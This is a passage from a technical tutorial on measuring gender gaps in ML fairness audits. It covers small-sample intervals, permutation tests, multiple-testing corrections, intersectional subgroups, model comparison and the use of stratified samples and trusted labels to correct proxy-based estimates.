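Bootstrapping is another common choice. The auditor repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from her own data, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and records how much the gap varies. Choi and colleagues recommend it when nobody can collect more data. Ferrara and colleagues found that it fails in the same way as the Wald interval, and for the group of two it gave the identical range. Their finding is more relevant for small groups, because if the model found all 12 women, every resample also contains 12 women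 the model found, and resampling cannot show that the model might miss a thirteenth. Bootstrapping remains useful in larger groups for metrics that are not simple proportions.

### Shuffling the gender labels

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the measured one. The auditor shuffles the gender labels among the records, recomputes the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the measured one.

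In the last example, the model missed 6 of 40 truly positive people, and all six were men. If the auditor shuffles the gender labels among those 40, all six misses are men in 9.8% of shuffles. Another 5.5% produce a gap at least as large in the other direction, so the p-value is 0.15. Chance therefore produces a gap this large fairly often, even though the gap was significant according to the Wald interval.

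It matters which records the auditor shuffles. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 people, with 80% of one group and 20% of the other truly positive. The model missed 10% of the truly positive people in each group, so it was fair by this measure. A test at the 5% level should therefore have raised a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Method | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Shuffle everyone, compare gaps | 12.2% |
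| Shuffle everyone, compare gaps divided by their standard errors | 4.9% |
| Basic bootstrap | 10.8% |

The real groups contained about 160 and 40 truly positive people. Shuffling everyone puts about 100 of them in each group, so the shuffled gaps vary less than real ones, with a standard error of 0.042 compared with 0.053. An ordinary gap then looks unusual, and the variance formula predicts false alarms in about 12% of tests, close to the simulated figure.

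A plain shuffle tests whether the two groups are alike in every respect, including the share of members who are truly positive, but the auditor only wants to know whether the model's error rates are equal. Dividing each gap by its own standard error (studentizing) corrects for this in large samples. For a TPR, the auditor can also shuffle gender labels only among truly positive people. The example of 40 people does this, so every shuffle keeps 12 women and 28 men.

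A small p-value shows that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but not that the gap is large or that the model caused it. If women with labels differ from women without them, as in the earlier complete-case example, a big enough sample will give a tiny p-value for a gap in the wrong direction.

Vasudevan and Kenthapadi illustrate the first limit with a model trained on the Adult dataset. Its TPR was 51% for women and 59% for men, and its FPR was 7% for women and 17% for men. Permutation tests gave p-values of 0.0 for both gaps. They leave the user to decide whether a significant difference is worth acting on. In the same experiment, they copied about 7,400 test records until they had 10 million, to measure computing speed. A test on the enlarged data would count each person more than a thousand times, so almost any gap would become significant.

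A large p-value is even easier to misread. In the country with 12 women, the test would miss the true 5-point gap 94% of the time, so a "not significant" result is almost no evidence about whether the model is fair. The choice of test can make this worse. *FairTree* (2026) simulated 500 cases with a real difference in the model's error between two groups. A permutation test had low power whatever the smaller group's share, while a fluctuation test kept high power even when that share was 20%.

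### A test that switches methods at 30 cases

Many audits skip statistical tests and flag a model when a gap exceeds a fixed limit, such as ten percentage points. Ferrara and colleagues compared such a limit with their own test over 20 random splits of COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. For one small group, the fixed limit flagged the model in about half the splits, while their test gave the same answer in all of them. In large groups, a fixed limit can miss a small gap that is clearly real.

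The size-adaptive test counts selected and unselected people inside and outside the group, which gives four cells. It uses the Wald interval if every cell has at least 30 people and the Bayesian interval otherwise, and it reports a violation when the interval excludes zero. The same procedure works for the TPR if the auditor counts only people whose true label is positive.

The figure of 30 is a rule of thumb. To check it, Ferrara and colleagues tried other values on the Adult dataset and counted the violations across all groups and splits. The total fell from 1,159 with a switch at one case to 1,098 at ten, and stayed between 1,096 and 1,098 for every value up to 1,000, so the exact choice hardly matters above ten. The experiment cannot show that the reported violations are real, because nobody knows the true gaps in the Adult data.

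They also calculated how extreme the results in a small group must be before the test can report a disadvantage. For a group of ten people:

| Share of everyone whom the model rejects | Rejections needed in a group of 10 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 50% | 9 |

If a model rejects 90% of everyone, rejecting all ten people in a group is not enough to show that it rejects that group more often. The group needs at least 35 people, all of them rejected. A fair model would reject 35 people in a row about 2.5% of the time, which is the limit for one side of a 95% interval. This is a serious restriction for web-scale systems, because many select only a small share of the people they score.

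The same arithmetic applies to the 12 truly positive women. Against a large group of men with a TPR of 80%, the test would show a disadvantage only if the model missed at least six of the women, a TPR of 50% or lower.

An interval also helps identify which pass-or-fail verdicts are fragile. *Same Model, Different People* reran models under different numerical settings, such as lower precision, which can slightly change their outputs. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the limit of five percentage points, 6 changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. This supports reporting intervals, although the researchers made the comparison after seeing the results.

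### Fifty samples of the same biographies

Most auditors have only one sample, so they cannot see how much their gap would change with another. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) used Bios, a collection of about 400,000 online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. They drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies. For each sample, they trained a language model on 70% of the biographies to predict people's occupations and measured the gender gaps on the other 30%.

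In samples of 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, some gaps changed sign from one sample to another. In most samples, the model found female surgeons less often than male ones, but in some it found them more often. For physicians, the gap in selection rates usually favoured women but sometimes favoured men. An auditor with only one of these samples could have reported a disadvantage for either gender.

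The counts explain why. A sample of 10,000 contained 51 female surgeons, so about 15 of them were in the test set, along with some 87 male surgeons. The model labelled only 41 people as surgeons, and 30 of those were right, for a TPR of about 29%. The variance formula then gives a standard error of about 13 points for the TPR gap. Jourdan and colleagues report a spread of about 0.1, which is similar. (They call this figure a variance, but a variance of 0.1 would mean a typical error of 32 points.)

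The spread comes from both the test data and the models, because each sample also produced a new model, and some models may have been fairer than others. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems, measured only the uncertainty from the test data. One of its groups was an "unknown" bucket of 42 people. It computed its intervals by resampling the test data 5,000 times while holding the learned parameters fixed. An auditor judging one deployed model needs this kind of interval, but a team choosing a training method also needs to know how much the gap varies between trained models.

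Jourdan and colleagues recommend the selection rate gap for small samples because it varied least, by about one point. This comparison makes the metric look better than it is, although it does use more people than the TPR gap. The model labelled only 41 of 3,000 people (1.4%) as surgeons, so the selection rate gap could hardly be large. *Is a Fairness Metric Score Enough to Assess Discrimination Biases*, a shorter account of the experiment, plots the surgeons' selection rate gaps on an axis from −0.04 to 0 and their TPR gaps on one from −0.4 to 0.3. An error of one point is substantial on the first scale. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that changing the metric to suit the sample size may be inappropriate, because the metrics measure different things.

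### Gender benchmarks for language models

Researchers often test language models on sentences written for the purpose, so no gender labels are missing, but the test sets can still be too small. Coreference resolution systems, for example, work out whom a pronoun refers to. Using the Bernstein bound, Ethayarajh calculated that it would take 11,903 examples to show that such a system is five points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that don't. WinoBias, the largest dataset for testing this at the time, had 3,160 examples, enough to establish only a gap of at least 9.75 points.

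The calculation assumes the largest possible variance, which is 4. With two groups of equal size, each example contributes 0 to the gap if the system gets it right, and plus or minus 2 if it gets it wrong. The variance can reach 4 only if the system gets every example wrong, in which case there is no gap in accuracy. If the error rates are 20% and 25%, the variance is about 0.9. The same bound then requires about 2,750 examples, fewer than WinoBias has, and a Wald interval requires about 1,070.

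The figure of 11,903 is therefore far too high for a reasonably accurate system. But the calculation also underestimates the sample needed in one respect, because it only finds the size at which a measured gap of five points would exclude zero. If the true gap is five points, about half of all samples will show a smaller one. For 80% power, the formula given earlier requires about 2,180 examples in total.

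Current benchmarks vary widely in size. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on the gender questions from four datasets. Each question had a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and an "unknown" option.

| Dataset | Gender questions |
|---|---|
| BBQ | 5,671 |
| SocioEconomicQA | About 2,060 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 262 |
| StereoSet | 255 |

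Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous. The right answer to these is "unknown", and good models usually choose it, which leaves few answers that could reveal a preference. Qwen2.5-32B answered "unknown" to 99.89% of the 2,836 ambiguous questions, leaving only about three other answers, and received a score of −1, the strongest possible preference for anti-stereotypical answers. The paper's stated formula divides by all the questions and would give a score close to zero, so the −1 seems to come from dividing by those three. Three answers would all fall on the same side a quarter of the time by chance.

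On CrowS-Pairs, asking the model Mistral-7B to reason step by step lowered its stereotype score from 0.0420 to 0.0382, and the results table marks the lower score as better. With 262 questions, these scores correspond to 11 and 10 more stereotypical than anti-stereotypical answers, so the improvement amounts to one answer. The 95% margin of error for the first score alone is about 0.067.

Other tests are similar in size. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses 340 pairs of sentences that differ only in a gendered word, such as "man" or "woman", to study how models represent gender internally. If researchers used these pairs to compare two independent rates near 50%, the minimum detectable gap would be about 11 points. Comparing the two sentences within each pair can lower that minimum, because differences between topics cancel out.

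Repeating the same prompts adds less information than testing new ones. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) asked models to suggest names for people in 96 contexts, such as academic fields and sports, and ran each prompt 100 times, which gave 9,600 names per model in English. The repeats give a precise estimate of how a model responds to those 96 prompts, but little information about how it would respond to others. If 50% of the names were female and every answer were independent, the 95% margin of error would be one percentage point. If the model always gave the same gender for the same prompt, there would be only 96 independent answers, and the margin of error for prompts in general would be ten percentage points.

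## Comparing many groups, countries or models at once

Auditors of a global platform usually measure several gender gaps. They may compare women and men in 60 countries, split each country by age, and repeat the work for several versions of a model. A confidence interval designed for one gap chosen in advance is unreliable for the largest gap in a long list, because the auditor picked that gap for being large.

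### The best and worst of 100 identical groups

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 0.8 in each of 100 groups, and each group has 50 people. The measured accuracy of any one group has no statistical bias, and its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) = 0.057. Among 100 such groups, the luckiest typically lands about 2.5 standard errors above 0.8 and the unluckiest about 2.5 below. The expected difference between best and worst is therefore:

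5.0 × 0.057 ≈ 0.28

An auditor would report a gap of about 28 percentage points when the true one is zero. Each estimate is right on average, but taking the maximum favours groups whose error happened to be positive, and taking the minimum favours those whose error was negative. The inflation grows quickly over the first few groups and then more slowly:

| Number of groups (50 people each) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
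|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap between best and worst, in points | 6 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 | 28 |

This statistical bias shrinks as the groups grow, unlike the bias from missing labels. With 5,000 people in each of the 100 groups, the expected gap would be under three points.

The inflation also distorts comparisons between attributes. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) discusses an auditor who compares a text classifier's accuracy across 15 age groups and across 40 languages. If 5,000 people were spread evenly over the groups and the true accuracy were 0.8 for everyone, the expected gap between the best and worst groups would be about 8 points for age and 15 for language. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model performs less evenly across languages than across ages, when the language gap is larger only because the same people were divided into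 more and smaller groups.

*FairLLaVA*, the study of chest X-ray reports mentioned earlier, measures its gaps this way across two genders, three age groups and five racial groups. One of its tables lists 1,381 test samples from White patients but only 77 from Asian and 51 from Hispanic patients. If individual scores vary about equally within each group, the random error of the Hispanic average is about five times that of the White average. The measured racial gap would therefore tend to be larger than the gender gap even if the model worked equally well for everyone.

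The study combines the gap with overall quality in one score, overall ÷ (1 + gap), which is very sensitive when the gap is small. On one measure of clinical correctness, the new method reduced the gender gap from 2.23 to 0.47 points, while overall quality fell slightly, from 29.80 to 28.52. The combined score doubled, from 9.24 to 19.40. If the new method's gap were one point larger, the score would be only 11.5. When the researchers resampled their test data 1,000 times, both the gaps and the combined scores varied widely, so they advise reading each score with its confidence interval.

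### Summaries that count noise as disparity

An auditor might hope to avoid the problem by using a summary that does not depend on the two most extreme groups. Lum and colleagues collected six summaries from research papers, software and general statistics:

- the difference between the highest and lowest rate
- the ratio of the highest to the lowest
- the largest distance from the average
- the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the average
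- the variance across groups
- the generalized entropy index, a measure borrowed from research on economic inequality, which LinkedIn's LiFT library uses

In a simulation of about 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all six summaries overstated the true disparity. The overstatement grew with the number of groups because each group was smaller. Averaging does not remove this error. The mean absolute deviation, for example, ignores the sign of each distance, so a group that lands too high cannot cancel one that lands too low. When the groups are truly equal, every random error counts as disparity.

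For the variance, the size of the error has an exact formula. Let μₖ be the true rate of group k, Yₖ the measured rate, σₖ² the sampling variance of Yₖ, and K the number of groups. A bar marks the average over groups. The measured variance is

V(Y) = Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)² ÷ (K − 1)

and its sum of squares equals ΣYₖ² − KȲ². Over repeated samples, the average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. If the groups are independent,

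E[Yₖ²] = μₖ² + σₖ² and E[Ȳ²] = μ̄² + Σσₖ² ÷ K²

Substituting these gives an expected sum of squares of Σ(μₖ − μ̄)² + (1 − 1/K)Σσₖ². Dividing by K − 1 leaves:

E[V(Y)] = V(μ) + (average of σₖ²)

The measured variance exceeds the true variance by the groups' average sampling variance. In the example of 100 groups, that is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.0032, so the measured rates would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points even though the true rates are identical. To correct the estimate, the auditor calculates Yₖ(1 − Yₖ) ÷ nₖ for each group of nₖ people and subtracts the average of these values from V(Y). If the result is negative, she reports zero. Lum and colleagues trace this correction to the statistician William Cochran in 1954. Researchers who combine the results of many medical or educational studies use it to separate real differences between studies from noise.

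### Why the bootstrap needs a second correction

The corrected variance still needs an interval, and bootstrapping within each group is the obvious way to get one. Lum and colleagues found that this fails badly, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. The original sample has already moved each group's rate away from its true value, and each resample moves it again. For a group of n people with true rate μ, the variance of a resampled rate is

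2μ(1 − μ) ÷ n − μ(1 − μ) ÷ n²

The second term is tiny unless the group is very small, so resampling roughly doubles the noise. In the 100-group example, the variance across groups in a resample averages about 0.0064. The ordinary correction removes 0.0032, which leaves 0.0032 of apparent disparity where there is none. The double correction subtracts the full expression above, with the resampled rate in place of μ, which removes the noise from both the original sampling and the resampling.

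Lum and colleagues tested the three methods on 100 groups in four scenarios, with 1,000 runs each. The table gives the interval coverage, which should be 95%.

| True accuracy | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 in every group | 50 each | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 0.8 in every group | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 50 each | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
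| 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were equal, the first two methods never gave an interval that included zero. The double correction's coverage exceeds 95% there because a variance cannot be negative, so its interval can miss zero only by lying above it. In the lower rows, the true variance was 0.055 and the noise added only about 0.004 per layer, but the uncorrected intervals were so narrow that they still missed the true value in most runs.

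The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult income dataset and compared its selection rate, FPR and TPR across five racial groups, eight age groups and their 40 combinations. In the test set, American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the records and people over 85 made up 0.1%, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals for the TPR disparity excluded zero for both race and age, which would have suggested a clear disparity. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the true TPRs may still differ, but there is not enough evidence in these data to establish that they do.

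The variance across groups also doesn't identify which group the model serves badly. If 99 groups have a true accuracy of 0.8 and one has 0.4, the true variance is 0.0016, half the variance that noise alone adds with 50 people per group. To find that group, the auditor has to test the groups one by one.

### Testing for a gender gap in 60 countries

If an auditor tests for a gender gap in each of 60 countries at the 5% level, and the model is fair in all of them, she should expect 60 × 0.05 = 3 false alarms. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A report that named only the three countries with significant gaps would make these false alarms look like real gaps.

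The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 60 = 0.00083 here. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the countries flagged. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × 0.05 ÷ m. She then flags every country up to that rank. With invented p-values for 60 countries, all but seven of them above 0.05:

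| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged by Bonferroni | Flagged by Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0017 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0090 | 0.0042 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.0210 | 0.0050 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.0380 | 0.0058 | No | No |

Without a correction, the auditor would flag seven countries. The Bonferroni correction reduces this to one, and Benjamini–Hochberg reduces it to four. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the country with the third-smallest p-value, even though that p-value is above its own limit, because the fourth-smallest is below its limit.

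Which error rate to control depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish flagging a group as badly served from certifying that the model works well enough for it. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they limit the chance of any false certificate but only the false discovery rate for flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is valid when the groups do not overlap, which holds for gender gaps in separate countries if each member belongs to only one country.

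Both corrections reduce power, which is already low for small countries. The table uses the true TPRs from the previous section (0.75 for women and 0.80 for men) and the same normal approximation, which is rough for the smallest country.

| Truly positive people | Minimum detectable gap, single test | Same, 60 tests with Bonferroni | Chance of finding a 5-point gap, single test | Same, 60 tests with Bonferroni |
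|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 women, 28 men | 41 points | 61 points | 6% | 0.1% |
| 100 of each | 17 points | 25 points | 14% | 0.6% |
| 1,090 of each | 5 points | 7.5 points | 80% | 29% |

The auditor would need about 2,430 truly positive people of each gender to regain 80% power in the last row. Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict than Bonferroni when many countries have real gaps, but it helps little when only one or two do, because its threshold for the smallest p-value is the same as Bonferroni's.

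The Bonferroni correction makes some results impossible to flag, however bad they look. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* gives 35 people as the smallest group in which a test can show a disadvantage when a model rejects 90% of everyone. If the auditor tests 60 groups with Bonferroni, that minimum rises to 74. In the country with 12 women and 28 men, suppose the model misses six of the 40 people. A permutation test at the 5% level reports a disadvantage for women if at least five of the six are women, but after Bonferroni it does so only if all six are.

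Each tiny country also adds a test, which makes the significance level stricter for all the others. An auditor may drop countries too small for any plausible gap to reach significance, provided she decides by group size before looking at the gaps. With 20 countries left, the Bonferroni level rises from 0.00083 to 0.0025. Lum and colleagues object that removing small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginal. The auditor should at least list these countries as untested, or estimate their gaps by borrowing information from other countries (covered in the next section). If she can still choose how much data to collect, she can plan for the stricter level. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to do this when the groups differ in size.

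Cherian and Candès built confidence bounds that hold for all groups at once. The simplest method gives every group the same margin of error, and the smallest group determines how wide it has to be. They rescale the margins so that large groups get tighter ones, while bounds for very small groups stay loose. In one simulation, their certification method certified 14.5% of adequate groups with 100 records and 70.9% with 1,600.

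In large countries the opposite problem arises, because a test against zero will flag gaps too small to matter. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance the auditor fixes in advance, such as five points. Their first test certifies a violation. It raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the gap is exactly at the tolerance, and almost never when the gap is well inside it and the group is large. Their second test screens for early warnings. With their settings, its more sensitive version raises an alarm 12.6% of the time at the tolerance and 5% of the time inside it, however large the group. Sixty large countries that are all well within tolerance would still produce about three warnings, so Tang and colleagues caution against treating a warning as a formal finding.

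### Gender combined with other attributes

A model can treat women and men equally overall and still fail women in one country. Suppose two countries have the same number of members, half of them women. The model selects every woman and no man in the first country, and every man and no woman in the second. Overall selection rates are the same for both genders and both countries, but the gender gap within each country is 100 percentage points. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) named this problem and proposed auditing a large collection of subgroups instead of a few broad ones.

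The number of subgroups grows very fast as attributes are combined. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes a plausible European case with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2³ × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups. Testing each group at the 5% level would give about 130 false alarms if the model were fair to all of them.

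The lowest-scoring group in such a list is often a very small one. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for the subgroup with the lowest measured accuracy in each of 18 datasets common in fairness research. In four of them, that subgroup had ten people or fewer. In a German credit dataset it was two divorced or separated men aged 25 or under, and in a US survey it was two girls of Greek descent under 18.

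One response is to multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, as *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* does. This makes the estimates more stable because the noisiest gaps count least. Himmelreich and colleagues object that it lowers the standard for the people an audit should protect. If the limit is 0.01, the weighted gap for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about every member. The weighting also discourages data collection. If a model is 70 percentage points less accurate for a group with 1% of the records, the weighted gap is 0.007. Collecting records until the group makes up 20% raises the weighted gap to 0.14, although the model treats the group no worse.

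Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether the model is accurate enough for every group, and propose two measures. The optimist's measure is the lowest upper confidence limit of any group, and the pessimist's is the lowest lower limit. Neither depends on a group's share of the population, but both take the most extreme of many noisy values. In the example of 100 groups of 50 people with a true accuracy of 0.8, the optimist's measure would be about 0.77 and the pessimist's about 0.55, so even the optimist's would understate the model's accuracy. In the US survey, a subgroup of one person pushed the pessimist's measure below zero. The paper presents the two measures as illustrations and leaves the correction for multiple testing to later work.

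When groups overlap, the number of flagged groups can exaggerate how widespread a problem is. Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, over combinations of race, sex and age, with a false discovery rate of 10%. They flagged three groups in which a "high-risk" label was correct less often than average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so all three flags may reflect a single problem among young white women. Their procedure is still valid for overlapping groups when the outcome is a yes or no.

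### Choosing between models

Teams also compare gaps when they choose which model to deploy. Suppose 20 candidate models all have a true gap of 5 points, and each measured gap has an independent standard error of 3 points. The smallest measured gap would typically be about half a point. A team that chose that model would think it had nearly eliminated the disparity, but the model's gap on new data would still average 5 points. Candidates tested on the same people share some of their random error, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

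Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, estimated how often the apparent winner of a comparison is really better. They use the Bayesian method from the previous section, with a flat prior, to draw many plausible results for both models. The share of draws in which one model beats the other on both accuracy and the TPR gap is the probability that it is really better on both. (They treat differences of less than one point as ties.)

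For the small German Credit dataset, the researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The ten results are not independent because the training sets overlap, so the researchers reduced the counts to compensate. With a common estimate of the overlap's effect, 1,000 people count as about 530.

| Dataset | Apparent winner: accuracy, TPR gap | Apparent loser: accuracy, TPR gap | Probability that the winner is better on both | Probability that the loser is better on both |
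|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.805, 0.05 | 0.805, 0.14 | 0.30 | not given |
| Adult | 0.84, 0.07 | 0.83, 0.09 | 0.41 | not given |
| German Credit | 0.73, 0.05 | 0.71, 0.11 | 0.305 | 0.157 |
| German Credit | 0.69, 0.05 | 0.61, 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| German Credit | 0.71, 0.11 | 0.61, 0.15 | 0.144 | 0.322 |

In all five comparisons, the apparent winner had no more than a 50% chance of being better on both measures. In the last one, the apparent loser was more than twice as likely as the apparent winner to be better on both.

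In the first row, the uncertainty is mainly about accuracy, on which the two models were tied, rather than fairness. Barrainkua and colleagues give a further probability of 0.69 that the loser is more accurate but less fair, which brings the probability that the winner has the smaller gap to about 0.99. The last row is harder to explain by chance, because a ten-point difference in accuracy on 1,000 people should seldom reverse. The result may partly reflect differences between the published scores and the researchers' own reruns of the models. The method also appears to draw the two models' counts separately, although both models made decisions about the same people, and this would overstate the uncertainty of the comparison.

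Barrainkua and colleagues repeated the cross-validation on German Credit with 10,000 different random splits, this time comparing age groups, and found that the TPR gaps varied more than the accuracies. With a different split, a team could have ranked the same methods differently. Before choosing a model for its smaller gap, a team should compare the candidates on the same people and compute an interval for the difference between their gaps. It should then measure the chosen model's gap again on records not used to choose it.

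## Getting a more reliable estimate

If the intervals are too wide, or the labelled people seem to differ from everyone else, the auditor needs more information. She can ask a carefully chosen sample of people for their gender, or borrow information from proxy probabilities, model scores or other countries. Borrowing is cheaper, but it relies on assumptions that she can usually check only with reliable gender labels, so it makes sense to collect some first.

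### Labelling a designed sample

The country described earlier has about 2,000 truly positive members, but the auditor has gender labels for only 40 of them. If she asked 400 random members for their gender, only about four would be truly positive. If she knows everyone's outcome, she can draw all 400 from the truly positive members instead. About 120 would be women and 280 men, and the margin of error for the TPR gap would fall from 29 percentage points to 9.

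This is a simple use of stratified sampling, which divides the records into strata using information known for everyone and draws a set number at random from each stratum. The sampling rates can differ. Suppose the model found 1,600 of the 2,000 truly positive members and missed 400. The auditor draws 200 people from each stratum, so each found member has a 1 in 8 chance of selection and each missed member a 1 in 2 chance. If everyone answers, the sample might look like this:

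| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model, in the sample | 60 | 140 |
| Missed by the model, in the sample | 80 | 120 |
| Found, each counted 8 times | 480 | 1,120 |
| Missed, each counted twice | 160 | 240 |
| TPR from the raw sample | 43% | 54% |
| TPR from the weighted totals | 75% | 82% |

The raw TPRs are far too low because the auditor deliberately drew too many missed people. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator corrects this by dividing each sampled case by its chance of selection, πᵢ:

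estimated total = Σ yᵢ ÷ πᵢ

For the number of women found, yᵢ is 1 for each woman the model found and 0 for everyone else. The estimated total has no statistical bias if every record had some chance of selection. The TPR is a ratio of two such totals and is nearly unbiased in samples of this size. The margin of error for the gap is about 7 points, compared with 9 for a plain random sample of 400 truly positive people. The weights work like those in the earlier section on missing labels, but here the auditor set the chances of selection herself, so she does not have to estimate them.

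For a ranking, it helps to sample more heavily near the top, where people look most. In *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021) gave an item at rank r in a list of length R a sampling weight roughly proportional to log(R ÷ r). They sorted the items by weight, cut the list into buckets, drew buckets according to their total weight, and picked items at random within each bucket. Dividing each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection corrects for favouring the top.

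They tested the method on 800 simulated ranking systems with 90% of the group labels hidden. One metric was a group's exposure, and another was the squared difference between its share of the top 30 places and a target share. The table gives the typical error and the rank correlation (Kendall's tau), which is 1 if the estimates rank the systems in the right order of fairness.

| Method, with 10% of labels | Exposure: error | Exposure: rank correlation | Squared difference: error | Squared difference: rank correlation |
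|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the unlabelled items | 0.141 | 0.56 | 0.110 | 0.60 |
| Uniform sample | 0.042 | 0.71 | 0.035 | 0.80 |
| Top-heavy sample | 0.034 | 0.83 | 0.030 | 0.80 |

Dropping unlabelled items from a ranking is a form of complete-case estimation. Lower items move up to fill the gaps, and the method consistently overstated the disparity. Kırnap and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10% to 90% of the labels. Their estimator gave the better rank correlation throughout, and its advantage grew as labels became scarcer. Sampling more heavily from the top of the ranking helped mainly with exposure. A uniform sample had the smaller error for the absolute difference from the target share, at 0.025 compared with 0.033.

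Of these estimates, only the shares and exposures are unbiased, although the paper calls them all unbiased. Squaring a noisy difference adds its sampling variance to the result, just as noise inflated the variance across groups in the previous section.

### When some of the sample do not answer

In that experiment, every sampled item received a label. An auditor who has to ask people for their gender can't control who answers. Suppose that, in the sample of 400, 30% of the women the model missed answer, as do 60% of everyone else. The weighted TPR is then 86% for women and 82% for men. The gap favours women by 3 points, whereas with full response it favoured men by 7. A larger sample would have the same problem.

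The auditor can see that 60% of found people answered but only 48% of missed people did. Giving more weight to the missed people to compensate makes the estimate slightly worse, because the adjustment assumes that missed women and missed men were equally likely to answer. The estimated gap is then 4 points in women's favour.

Even mild selection can bias estimates from a large sample. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used PRISM, a dataset of 68,371 chatbot responses rated by 1,500 people. They sampled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of the others, then calculated average ratings as if the sample were random. With 5% of the ratings sampled, the correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion had a magnitude of only about 0.03. The averages stayed wrong as the sample grew, and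 the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

The auditor can follow up more persistently with a random subset of the people who did not answer, to learn how they differ from those who did. Some will still refuse, and the auditor can allow for them with the bounds described earlier.

### Correcting gender probabilities with trusted labels

A survey of a few hundred people gives trustworthy labels but a noisy gap. Probabilities inferred from names cover almost everyone, but they can bias the gap. The auditor can combine the two by using the survey to measure the error in the probabilities. If pᵢ is person i's probability of being a woman, and Aᵢ is 1 if she really is one, then:

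estimated women selected = Σ pᵢŶᵢ over everyone + Σ (Aᵢ − pᵢ)Ŷᵢ ÷ πᵢ over the trusted sample

The first sum is the weighted proxy estimate, and the second is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of its error. Machine learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator. Kawano and colleagues use it to fill in missing outcomes, but the same formula works for missing gender labels.

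In the earlier example of 2,000 people, half of them women, the true gap was 10 points, but weighting by the name probabilities gave only 6.4. Suppose the auditor learns the gender of a random 200 of these people. On average, the model has selected 110 of them, including 50 women, but the name probabilities for the 110 add up to 51.8 women. Each sampled person represents ten people, so the auditor multiplies the excess of 1.8 by ten and moves 18 people from the proxy's estimate of selected women (518) to its estimate of selected men (582). The corrected selection rates are 50% for women and 60% for men, which gives the true gap of 10 points.

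The correction adds sampling variance. The corrected gap has a standard error of about 4.6 points, compared with 7 using the 200 trusted labels alone, so adding the names reduces the error as much as 270 extra labels would. But the uncorrected proxy's total error, from statistical bias and sampling variance combined, is only about 4 points. With 200 labels, the correction therefore removes the bias without making the estimate more accurate overall. With 400 labels, the corrected gap's error falls to 3.5 points.

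The trusted set has to meet several conditions:

- It must be a random sample of the audited population, or a sample with known chances of selection.
- It must hold the true gender, the inferred probability and the model's decision for the same people. A list of names with verified genders can show how often the proxy is wrong, but not whether its errors are related to the model's decisions.
- For a TPR, it must also hold true outcomes and include enough truly positive women and men.

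Volunteers who fill in a survey, such as LinkedIn's on race and ethnicity, do not automatically meet the first condition.

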